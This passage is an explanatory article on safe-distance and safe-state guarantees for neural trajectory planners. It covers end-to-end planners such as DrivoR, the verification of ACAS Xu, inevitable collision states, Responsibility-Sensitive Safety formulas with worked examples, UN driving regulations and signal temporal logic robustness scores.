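# Safe-distance and safe-state guarantees for neural network trajectory planners

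## What a neural planner produces and what a safe-state guarantee says

A neural trajectory planner is a neural network that turns information about a vehicle's or robot's surroundings into a path to follow. Engineers build these planners for cars, mobile robots and drones, and closely related networks compute how an aircraft should turn when another comes near. The network learns from examples, often recordings of human drivers, so no engineer writes down the rule by which it keeps away from a cyclist. It may keep away from cyclists in every test and still output a path that passes too close in a traffic arrangement nobody tried. A safety guarantee is a claim that this cannot happen, or happens only with a stated small probability, as long as certain assumptions hold. What the guarantee covers depends on those assumptions and on the meaning of "safe", which engineers use in at least three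 senses.

### Between the sensors and the steering

*Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) distinguished two designs for automated cars. One builds a picture of the surroundings (lanes, signs, pedestrians) and then decides how to drive; the other maps camera images straight to driving actions. The first design had the early successes, but according to *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues, 2026), many recent models are "end-to-end", meaning they go directly from images to a plan.

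Whether a planner receives a list of objects or images affects what anyone can prove about it. A list of objects contains values such as a 30 m distance to the car ahead, so an engineer can write down the input region (the set of inputs for which a claim should hold) as a range of numbers. An image contains millions of pixel values, and no formula picks out the images that show a pedestrian. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, consider such a perceptual task very hard, if not impossible, to specify formally. It is easier to state precisely what the whole vehicle should do.

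A neural planner usually outputs a trajectory, a sequence of future positions with times. Each timed position is a waypoint, and a position together with a heading is a pose. A tracking controller then computes the steering, braking and acceleration that take the ego vehicle (the vehicle for which the network plans) along the trajectory. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) documents nuPlan, a driving benchmark in which the planner may output any sequence of poses, even one that no car could drive. A controller follows the sequence as closely as it can, and a simplified vehicle model computes where the controller's commands take the car. The driven path therefore differs from the planned one. A proof that every waypoint lies two metres from the nearest obstacle does not cover the car's actual motion without a bound on how far the car can deviate from the plan.

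### DrivoR and other current planners

*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) presents DrivoR, an end-to-end planner for cars. Zhang and colleagues still used it in November 2026 as the main model to improve on. DrivoR takes as input four camera images (front, front left, front right and back), the car's own poses, speeds and accelerations, and a driving command such as "left". Each image has 672 by 1,148 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the four images contain more than nine million numbers. An image encoder condenses the images into 64 vectors, and a decoder uses these to produce 64 candidate trajectories. Each trajectory is a list of poses $(x, y, \theta)$, where $x$ is the distance ahead, $y$ the distance to the side and $\theta$ the heading, all relative to the car's current pose. The trajectories cover four seconds, which Zhang and colleagues represent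 with eight poses, one every half second.

Another decoder gives every candidate six scores, and the candidate with the best combined score becomes the plan. DrivoR takes its standard weighting from a benchmark called NAVSIM:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is the score for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for making progress, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, and C for comfort. The sixth score, for driving in the permitted direction, has no weight in this version. NC multiplies everything else, so a path with an NC of zero scores zero overall.

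On the road, NC is only a prediction, even though it looks like a safety rule. Kirby and colleagues trained the scoring decoder to imitate an "oracle", a program that computes the true scores from recorded data, including where the other road users actually went. A car in traffic has no record of the future, so the network has to estimate the scores. If it overrates a path that leads into a cyclist, DrivoR has no later step that would catch the mistake. Users can adjust the weights, and when Kirby and colleagues tuned them for a harder benchmark, DrivoR drove more cautiously and made less progress.

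DrivoR is small for its kind, with about 40 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and takes 110 milliseconds per pass on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. It also scores well on *NAVSIM*, a benchmark that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) built from recorded real-world drives. The planner produces one four-second trajectory, a controller follows it in simulation, and the other road users move exactly as recorded, without reacting. DrivoR scores 99.0 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, against 100 for the human drivers. A scene loses its full point for a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and half a point for one with a static object, so a score of 99.0 over roughly 12,000 test scenes means that between 120 and 240 scenes had a collision that counted. Some collisions don't count, such as those that happen while the ego vehicle is standing still.

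Results are worse when the car starts somewhere a human driver would not have put it. One stage of the benchmark's second version shifts and rotates the car away from the recorded path, and DrivoR's collision score there drops to 90.2. In HUGSIM, a simulator in which the planner's decisions affect the situations it faces next, DrivoR completed 49.8 per cent of the road on average, still the best result among the planners Kirby and colleagues compared.

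Most planners of other designs also output a trajectory. A diffusion planner such as DiffusionDrive starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a trajectory. Vision-language-action models, which grew out of large models for images and text, can also produce text, but in the NAVSIM procedure that *BLUE* (2026) describes, they output a four-second trajectory for a controller to follow. Kirby and colleagues list collision scores of 98.2 for DiffusionDrive and 98.4 for AutoVLA, a vision-language-action model, both close to DrivoR's score. Verifying networks of this size requires specialized methods.

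Some networks output only the next action, so the path is built up one action at a time. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed its large table of rules into 45 small networks, each with 6 layers of 50 neurons. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses these networks. Seven numbers describe the situation, including the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds. Once a second, the network for that situation selects one of five advisories: a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict". Seven inputs are far easier to reason about than nine million, which helps explain why so much verification research has used these networks.

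### System, environment, property

Formal verification, as Seshia and colleagues set it out, needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property that the system must satisfy in that environment. It ends in a proof or in a counterexample, a concrete case in which the property fails. For a car with automatic emergency braking they write the property like this:

$$\mathbf{G}\,[\,\text{AV moving} \Rightarrow \text{dist}(x_{AV}, x_{env}) > \Delta\,]$$

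At every moment ($\mathbf{G}$, for "globally"), if the automated vehicle is moving, its distance from the objects around it must exceed $\Delta$. The required size of $\Delta$ has to be calculated separately. Because of the condition "AV moving", a stopped car satisfies the formula even if another car then drives into it.

In Bak and Tran's study, the system consists of the networks and an aircraft that flies at constant speed and follows each advisory instantly and exactly. The environment is one intruder that flies straight ahead at constant speed, and the sensors are perfect. The property is that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same height. These assumptions all favour the system, since real pilots react late and real intruders turn. Bak and Tran still found counterexamples. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's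 path when the network turned it back into it. The counterexamples are a stronger result than a proof would have been under these assumptions, because neither bad sensors nor a slow pilot can explain the failures.

Most earlier work on these networks had asked a narrower question, for example whether the network always commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This is open-loop verification. In the definition that Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) give in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, it checks whether the network's outputs for a given set of inputs have a certain property. Closed-loop verification treats the network as the controller of a moving system and asks where the system can end up. An open-loop proof does not settle the closed-loop question: the turn may come too late, or the advisory one second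 later may undo it. (Papers on driving benchmarks use the same two words differently. There, a test is closed-loop if the simulated car actually drives on the planner's decisions and the planner then sees the new situation. Such a test still covers only the cases that somebody ran.)

A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, given its model. Most methods achieve this by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output or every reachable position and may contain more. Computing the exact set of network outputs would also be sound, but it soon becomes impractical as networks grow. For networks of ReLU neurons, a common type that passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero, Kochdumper and colleagues say the exact set can have up to $2^v$ separate pieces for $v$ neurons in the worst case. A single ACAS Xu network has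 300 neurons.

Suppose a rule requires a clearance of 2 metres and the car can never come closer than 2.3 metres to the obstacle. An over-approximation of the car's reachable positions that stays 2.1 metres away proves that the car obeys the rule. A looser one that comes within 1.8 metres doesn't prove whether the car obeys or breaks the rule, because the positions closer than 2 metres may be ones the car can never reach. Many methods then split the inputs into smaller regions and try again until they find a proof or a real counterexample.

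A sound proof also applies only to the model it analyzes. Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but for a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid. They point out that this proof does not imply that the original system is safe.

### Three meanings of "safe state"

In the weakest sense, a state is safe if the vehicle is touching nothing. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) describes a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 metres away. The vehicle is touching nothing, but at that speed it will reach the wall in 0.07 seconds, less time than DrivoR needs for a single pass. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it would need about 48 metres to stop. It could stop within 2 metres only if it were travelling at about 20 km/h or less.

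Fraichard and Asama (2004) explored such situations in *Inevitable collision states*: states from which a collision eventually occurs no matter what trajectory the system follows. LaValle defines the set of them as

$$X_{ric} = \{\,x(0) \mid \text{for every control } \tilde{u} \text{ there is a } t>0 \text{ with } x(t) \in X_{obs}\,\}$$

where $X_{obs}$ contains the states in which the vehicle is in contact with an obstacle. A safe state in the strict sense is one outside $X_{ric}$, a state from which the ego vehicle can still avoid every collision. One way out is enough. For aircraft, *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) requires only that a single flyable, collision-free path exist. At low speed $X_{ric}$ is hardly larger than $X_{obs}$. It grows quickly as the vehicle speeds up, because stopping distance increases with the square of speed.

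With any short-horizon planner, a collision-free trajectory can still lead to an unavoidable collision. Suppose a wall too wide to steer around is 120 metres ahead, and the planner outputs four seconds of straight driving at 100 km/h. The trajectory ends after 111 metres, so every waypoint is free of contact. But the car needs 48 metres to stop, so after 72 metres, about 2.6 seconds into the plan, it passes the last point at which braking can prevent a collision. Planners normally replan before then, which can save the car, but the trajectory itself doesn't guarantee that they will.

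Deciding whether a state is safe in this sense is hard, partly because the answer depends on what everyone else will do. Fraichard explains in the magazine *ERCIM News* that if the planner allows for every position an obstacle could reach, the blocked area grows with time until no safe path remains. If the planner uses probabilities instead, it can reduce the risk of a collision but can't rule one out. Fraichard therefore proposes a weaker guarantee, called passive motion safety, that the vehicle will at least be at rest if a collision happens. If every moving thing on the road observed it, there would be no collisions. The "AV moving" condition in the emergency braking formula weakens the guarantee in a similar way.

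Engineers and regulators also use "safe state" for a condition the vehicle falls back to when something goes wrong, such as standing at the roadside with its hazard lights on. The terms are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a May 2026 draft of the UN rules on automated driving in which "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table. "Mitigated" is accurate because some risk remains after the vehicle stops, for example that a lorry hits it. A fallback also helps only if the vehicle can reach it without a collision, which the car 2 metres from the wall cannot do. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it has to circle instead.

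### Four kinds of assurance

Four kinds of evidence can support a claim that a planner keeps a safe distance. A proof shows that the planner does so for every input in a stated region. A runtime check proves nothing about the network, but it tests each trajectory before the vehicle follows it and substitutes a fallback manoeuvre if the trajectory fails. A statistical bound gives an upper limit on the failure rate, provided that future situations resemble those in the sample. A test score records how the planner performed on a fixed set of cases and guarantees nothing about other cases.

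Xiang and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect anyone ever to verify all parts of an autonomous system, so they put much of their hope in run-time checks. The new UN regulations do not appear to require proof either. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses "no unreasonable risk" and have audited safety management, credible test environments and continuous monitoring after deployment.

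Random testing can miss collisions, however. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters through the ACAS Xu networks. When the two aircraft started at different heights and converged, a batch contained 0.07 collisions on average, so more than nine in ten batches contained none. Their closed-loop analysis of the same networks usually found a collision in less than a minute.

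## How the required distance is calculated

Seshia and colleagues' formula for emergency braking requires a moving car to stay more than $\Delta$ away from everything around it. The simplest choice for $\Delta$ is a constant, such as the 5 metres Larsen and colleagues used when they verified a controller with the model checker Uppaal. Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, dismissed that figure as a heuristic that nobody had shown to be safe. A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers 5 metres in a quarter of a second. A constant may be enough for a robot that never exceeds walking pace, but on a road the distance has to grow with speed. How fast it grows depends mostly on the rule's assumptions about braking.

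### From a time gap to a stopping distance

A time-gap rule adds a fixed distance to the distance the car covers in a set time:

$$d = d_0 + T\,v$$

The required distance is $d_0 + Tv$, where $d_0$ is the gap to keep at standstill, $T$ is the time gap and $v$ is the speed of the following car. A common benchmark problem for adaptive cruise control sets $d_0$ to 10 metres and $T$ to 1.4 seconds, so the required distance at 20 m/s is 38 metres.

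The time-gap rule is sound when both cars drive at the same speed $v$ and brake equally hard, and the follower starts to brake $T$ seconds after the leader. Both cars then travel equally far while braking, so the gap shrinks only by the $T\,v$ metres the follower covers before it reacts. If the leader brakes harder or was driving more slowly, the gap shrinks more. The formula does not include the leader's speed or braking, so it gives 38 metres whether the car ahead is driving at 20 m/s or standing still.

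A stopping-distance rule covers the broken-down car. A vehicle that brakes steadily at rate $b$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/(2b)$ before it stops, and during its reaction time $\rho$ it travels another $v\rho$:

$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 4 m/s², the required distance is 20 + 50 = 70 metres. The follower can then stop before it reaches the leader's current position, so the leader's actions don't matter unless it reverses. In flowing traffic, 70 metres is a gap of 3.5 seconds, and other drivers would keep moving into it.

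### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A moving leader also needs some distance to stop, and a rule that counts this distance can allow a smaller gap. The best-known such rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a rule that could be proved safe because test driving cannot provide enough evidence. Human drivers have a fatal accident roughly once in a million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again after any change to the planning software.

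Take a follower at speed $v_r$ (for "rear") and a leader at speed $v_f$ (for "front"), both moving forwards in the same lane. In the worst case the leader suddenly brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The follower doesn't react for $\rho$ seconds and may even be speeding up, by at most $a_{\text{max,accel}}$. In that time it covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}}$. From then on it brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until it stops. Adding up the follower's distances and subtracting the leader's braking distance gives the required gap between the follower's front and the leader's rear:

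$$d_{\min} = \left[\,v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative result counts as zero.

This formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify this by assuming that the follower brakes less hard than the leader. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the leader is therefore slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. So the gap must be smallest either at the start or at the end.

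When the gap becomes too small, RSS allows the follower one reaction time, during which it may accelerate by no more than $a_{\text{max,accel}}$. It must then brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the gap is sufficient again or it has stopped, and it may not set off while the gap is too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a follower who does this never runs into the leader. Each stretch of driving begins with a sufficient gap. If the gap becomes too small, the required braking prevents a collision until the gap is sufficient again or the car has stopped, and the next stretch begins from there. A car with several neighbours can calculate an acceleration limit for each one and obey the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, confirmed the lengthwise rule in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

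### A worked example

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s. The follower has a reaction time of 1 second, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the leader brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the follower covers 21 metres during the reaction time and reaches 22 m/s, then needs another 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The leader stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The required gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. The following table changes one assumption at a time.

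| Change from the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Reaction time 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Reaction time 2 s | 91.0 m |
| No acceleration during the reaction time | 45.0 m |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m |
| Follower brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 26.3 m |
| Leader brakes at 6 m/s² or less | 48.2 m |
| Leader brakes at 10 m/s² or less | 61.5 m |
| Leader can stop instantly | 81.5 m |
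| Leader drives at only 10 m/s | 75.3 m |
| Both cars drive at 30 m/s | 102.8 m |

The follower's brakes and reaction time affect the required distance more than the leader's brakes do. An extra second of reaction time adds 34.5 metres rather than 20, because the follower keeps accelerating during that second and then brakes from a higher speed.

A follower that keeps only the 38 metres of the time-gap rule would crash in the worst case of this example. The leader stops 63 metres ahead of the follower's starting point, and the follower hits it at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. If the follower's brakes were as good as the leader's, it would stop with nearly 12 metres to spare. Whether 38 metres is safe at a given speed therefore depends on the brakes of both cars, and the follower has information only about its own.

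For cars approaching each other head-on, RSS adds both stopping distances. With the numbers above and both cars braking at 4 m/s², the required gap is 163 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder, which shortens the gap.

### When the cars collide before they stop

Comparing stopping positions can give too small a gap when the follower has the better brakes. Suppose a car at 30 m/s is behind a lorry at 20 m/s, and both begin to brake at the same moment, the car at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 4 m/s². The car needs 56.25 metres to stop and the lorry 50 metres, so the comparison requires a gap of only 6.25 metres. But even with a gap of 10 metres, the car hits the lorry after about 1.4 seconds, because it closes the gap before it has slowed to the lorry's speed. The comparison misses this collision because it considers only where the vehicles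 would stop, which in this case is 3.75 metres apart with the car still behind.

The gap in such a case is smallest when the two speeds are equal. If the ego vehicle and the vehicle in front have speeds $v_e$ and $v_f$ and braking rates $b_e$ and $b_f$, the gap shrinks by $(v_e-v_f)^2/(2(b_e-b_f))$ before it grows again. For the car and the lorry this is 12.5 metres, twice the figure calculated from the stopping positions. The proof of the RSS formula excludes the case by assuming $a_{\text{min,brake}} < a_{\text{max,brake}}$. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a higher $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ for robotic cars, because these cars can brake more effectively than human drivers. If an engineer raised it above $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, the proof would no longer apply, and the formula could accept gaps that end in a collision.

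Rizaldi and Immler (2026), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, handle both situations. They wrote the definitions and proofs in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. In their version with a reaction time $\delta$, the follower holds its speed for $\delta$ seconds and then brakes. Rizaldi divides the possible outcomes into five cases:

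1. The follower stops short of the leader's starting position. There is no collision.
2. The follower's calculated stopping position is level with the leader's or beyond it. There must be a collision.
3. The follower's stopping position lies between the leader's starting and stopping positions, but it has already caught up with the leader by the end of the reaction time. There is a collision.
4. The follower's stopping position lies in the same range, it has not caught up by then, and it stops short of where the leader is at that moment. There is no collision.
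5. As in case 4, except that the follower stops at or beyond that point. Whether the cars collide depends on how their speeds change.

In case 5, the cars collide exactly when four things are true at once. The leader brakes more gently than the follower, it is the slower car when the follower starts to brake, the follower would stop first, and the remaining gap is no larger than the amount by which it will shrink. From these cases Rizaldi and Immler derived a checker with four distances:

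| Gap that is large enough | When the checker uses it |
|---|---|
| $v_e\delta + \frac{v_e^2}{2b_e}$ | Always |
| $(v_e-v_f)\delta + \frac{1}{2}b_f\delta^2 + \frac{v_e^2}{2b_e}$ | The leader's stopping time is at least $\delta$ |
| $(v_e-v_f)\delta + \frac{1}{2}b_f\delta^2 + \frac{(v_e-v_f+b_f\delta)^2}{2(b_e-b_f)}$ | Neither test above succeeds, and the first three conditions of case 5 hold |
| $v_e\delta + \frac{v_e^2}{2b_e} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$ | Neither of the first two tests succeeds, and the conditions of case 5 do not all hold |

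The first row is the stopping-distance rule, and the last is the RSS formula without acceleration. The checker is sound. It is also complete, meaning that it accepts every gap that does not lead to a collision in the model. According to Rizaldi, most earlier formulas in transport engineering were incomplete. Computers round numbers, so the version that runs on ordinary hardware calculates with intervals guaranteed to contain the exact values. That version is still sound but may reject a safe gap when the intervals are too wide.

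Rizaldi demonstrates it on a pair of cars from recorded American traffic. The follower drives at 13.7 m/s, the leader at 11.8 m/s, and the gap is 20.4 metres. With a reaction time of 1 second, the stopping-distance rule would require 25.7 metres, but the checker accepts the gap because the second row requires only 17.4 metres. These calculations assume two vehicles in one lane that never reverse and that brake at known, constant rates. On a real road, the follower can only estimate how hard the leader will brake.

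### Sideways gaps, pedestrians, robots and drones

RSS calculates the gap between cars side by side in much the same way. In the worst case both cars accelerate towards each other for the length of the reaction time, then both brake their sideways movement until it stops. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their sideways speeds towards each other, the required gap is

$$d_{\text{lat}} = \mu + \sum_{i=1,2}\left(\frac{u_i+u_{i,\rho}}{2}\,\rho + \frac{u_{i,\rho}^2}{2b_{\text{lat}}}\right), \qquad u_{i,\rho}=u_i+\rho\,a_{\text{lat}}$$

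where $a_{\text{lat}}$ and $b_{\text{lat}}$ are the sideways acceleration and braking rates, and $\mu$ is a small margin that must remain at the end. Let the reaction time be 1 second, $a_{\text{lat}}$ 0.2 m/s² and $b_{\text{lat}}$ 0.8 m/s². Two cars that keep straight need 0.25 metres plus the margin. If one of them drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 1.03 metres plus the margin. A situation is dangerous only if the lengthwise and the sideways gap are both too small, since otherwise cars could never pass each other. On bends, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure positions along and across the lane, so that a car following a curved lane does not count as moving sideways.

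Traffic law is often vaguer. The German traffic code requires "sufficient side clearance" when overtaking, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, for whom it has set the clearance at 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere since 2020. The code also forbids a driver who changes lanes to overtake from endangering those behind. The legal experts whom Rizaldi consulted took this to mean that the driver must leave a safe distance to the next vehicle in the new lane, so this clause again requires calculating a distance along the lane.

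Pedestrians have no lane and can change direction within a step, so a planner has to calculate who could be in front of the car before it stops, rather than subtract a braking distance for them. At 60 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 31 metres and 3.3 seconds to stop. Somebody walking at 5 km/h covers 4.6 metres in that time. A planner that allowed for every possible movement would have to slow down for anyone within 4.6 metres of its path, which on a city street means nearly everyone on the pavement. According to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), Althoff and colleagues calculate the area that other road users can reach but exclude behaviour that would make those road users solely responsible for an accident.

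Mobile robots commonly use the stopping-distance rule in reverse, as a speed limit. With a free distance $d$ ahead and a braking rate $b$, a robot may drive at no more than $\sqrt{2bd}$. A warehouse robot that brakes at 1 m/s² and has half a metre of free space may move at no more than 1 m/s, or slower when its reaction time is included. For industrial robots that work beside people, the specification ISO/TS 15066 also includes the person's movement. Unless sensors track the person's speed, the calculation assumes that the person approaches at 1.6 m/s until the robot has stopped. If stopping takes half a second, the person's movement adds 0.8 metres to the required separation.

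A drone with rotors can brake and hover, so the same calculation works in three dimensions. A fixed-wing drone has to turn away instead. At 20 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, its turning radius is 71 metres, so it needs at least that much room in front of a wide cliff. European law sets fixed distances from people on the ground. In one category of small drones, the pilot must keep the drone at least 30 metres from uninvolved people, or 5 metres in a low-speed mode that limits it to 3 m/s.

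### Distances in official rules

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires a driver to keep far enough behind another vehicle to avoid a collision if it suddenly slows down or stops. It gives no number. For one kind of automated driving, United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, at up to 130 km/h. Up to 60 km/h the required distance is a time gap that itself increases with speed:

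| Speed | Cars and vans | Buses and lorries |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 km/h | 1.0 s, 2.0 m | 1.2 s, 2.4 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s, 6.7 m | 1.6 s, 8.9 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s, 15.6 m | 2.0 s, 22.2 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s, 26.7 m | 2.4 s, 40.0 m |

Above 60 km/h, the country's minimum distances apply. An expert from Korea noted at a 2021 meeting that traffic rules governed the time gaps, according to minutes that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces.

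With the braking assumptions of the worked example, RSS would require 43.9 metres at 60 km/h, compared with 26.7 metres under the United Nations regulation's time gap. But the time gap is only a minimum, because the regulation also requires the system to avoid hitting a leader that brakes as hard as it can. When the leader brakes at 8 m/s², a car following exactly 26.7 metres behind has about 1.25 seconds to react if it brakes at 6 m/s², and just under 0.6 seconds if it can manage only 4 m/s².

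The duty to avoid this collision does not apply if the leader has just cut in and left less than the minimum distance. The regulation has a separate formula for cut-ins, based on the time to collision (the gap divided by the difference in speed). The system must avoid the collision if the other car holds its speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time to collision when it crosses into the lane exceeds $v_{rel}/(2\cdot 6) + 0.35$ seconds, where $v_{rel}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. This formula is the stopping-distance rule applied to the difference in speed, with braking at 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the ego vehicle is 10 m/s faster, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres.

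When the automated car itself changes lanes, the regulation says that the car behind should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², and that the gap must never fall below the distance the automated car travels in one second. The calculation assumes that the car behind starts braking 0.4 seconds after the automated car begins to cross the lane marking, provided that the automated car detected the other car's full width for at least one second while moving towards the marking. Otherwise the delay is 1.4 seconds. For an automated car at 25 m/s and another approaching at 35 m/s, the shorter delay gives a required gap of 45.7 metres. A supplement adopted in June 2025, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles.

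The regulation covers pedestrians even though they should not be on these roads. When the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h, close to the car's centre line. Above 60 km/h, it only needs strategies that make a collision less likely.

The UN's newer regulation for fully automated driving, number 185, takes a different approach. The UN adopted it on 24 June 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe drafts that rely more on evidence from the manufacturer, including a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe), than on strict pass/fail tests. The system is compared with a competent and careful human driver.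 In the draft wording summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they apply that standard, and no single approach is preferred. A manufacturer that relies on RSS would presumably have to defend its choice of parameters in the safety case.

IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the assumptions that a safety model must make about other road users in common situations, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake or how long others take to respond. It doesn't prescribe values for these parameters, so two manufacturers can both follow the standard and keep very different distances.

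### Objections to RSS

The most obvious weakness is the choice of parameters. A follower cannot know the leader's true maximum braking rate, and if the leader brakes harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, the proof no longer applies. Setting the value very high avoids this problem, but the follower must then treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off and want regulators to set the values. The parameters would then define what any driver, human or robotic, is entitled to assume about the others, with different values for wet or icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a related point: RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, and the line between them depends on what a society accepts, which measurements of braking cannot determine.

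Others object that the distances are too long for real traffic. The 56.5 metres in the worked example is a gap of 2.8 seconds, and in dense traffic another driver will fill it. RSS's developers say they designed it to prevent this problem, and *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to systems that assist human drivers, repeats the aim of agile driving that doesn't block traffic. The calculation supports them if the car reacts quickly and brakes hard enough. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and guaranteed braking at 6 m/s², the required gap at 20 m/s falls from 56.5 to 16.5 metres, or 0.8 seconds. But the car must achieve those values even with worn tyres and on a wet road. Another criticism is that the RSS calculation includes only two states, no reaction and firm braking, whereas a careful driver who sees trouble ahead eases off early and may never need to brake hard.

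The deepest disagreement is over what RSS guarantees. It aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, though the car may still be in one that others cause. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no stronger guarantee is possible, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it, and a car that had to avoid such situations would have to stay parked. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* agrees that no road user can ensure absolute safety through its own behaviour alone. RSS also requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, even when it has the right of way, and Regulation 157 states this rule in almost the same words.

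That rule helps only when a collision can still be avoided. Suppose a driver cuts in 20 metres ahead of the follower in the worked example, at the same speed, and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². The follower reacts as RSS requires and still hits the other car after 2.2 seconds. Under RSS, the driver who cut in is to blame. The collision does not contradict the proof, which covers only cases where the initial gap was sufficient.

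## Writing safe distance as a condition on the network's outputs

A verification program can use a rule for the required distance only if the rule is written as a condition the program can check. The emergency braking formula of Seshia and colleagues, with its minimum distance $\Delta$ for a moving car, describes a whole drive, whereas a neural network maps one list of numbers to another. Most verification programs can only handle simple comparisons between those numbers. Turning the formula into such comparisons takes several steps, some of which make the requirement stricter than the original rule.

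### Signal temporal logic and its score

Seshia and colleagues wrote the formula in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as speed or clearance. The simplest STL formulas compare one quantity with a number. Larger formulas combine these comparisons using "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then", and add the operators $\mathbf{G}$ ("always") and $\mathbf{F}$ ("eventually"), which can have a time window. For example, $\mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}(\text{clearance} > 2)$ requires more than 2 metres of clearance throughout the next four seconds. $\mathbf{F}_{[0,4]}(\text{speed} < 0.1)$ requires the car to nearly stop at some point in that window.

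For a given drive, a formula is either true or false. STL also defines a score, known as robustness, that measures how clearly the drive satisfies or breaks the formula:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| dist > Δ | dist − Δ |
| not A | the score of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| always A | the smallest score of A at any moment |
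| eventually A | the largest score of A at any moment |

"If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B". If a car counts as moving when its speed $v$ exceeds 0.1 m/s, the emergency braking formula therefore has the score

$$\rho = \min_t\, \max\big(0.1 - v(t),\ \text{dist}(t) - \Delta\big)$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 2 metres, and a moving car has clearances of 9.0, 6.5, 4.4, 3.0, 2.3, 2.6, 3.9 and 5.8 metres at its eight waypoints. The score is 0.3, the margin at the fifth waypoint, where the car comes closest. A positive score means the path satisfies the formula, and a negative score means it violates the formula. A path that stayed at 2.3 metres throughout would score the same, because the score depends only on the worst waypoint. A car standing half a metre behind another scores 0.1, but that score comes from the speed comparison and is in metres per second, so it can't be compared with a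 margin in metres.

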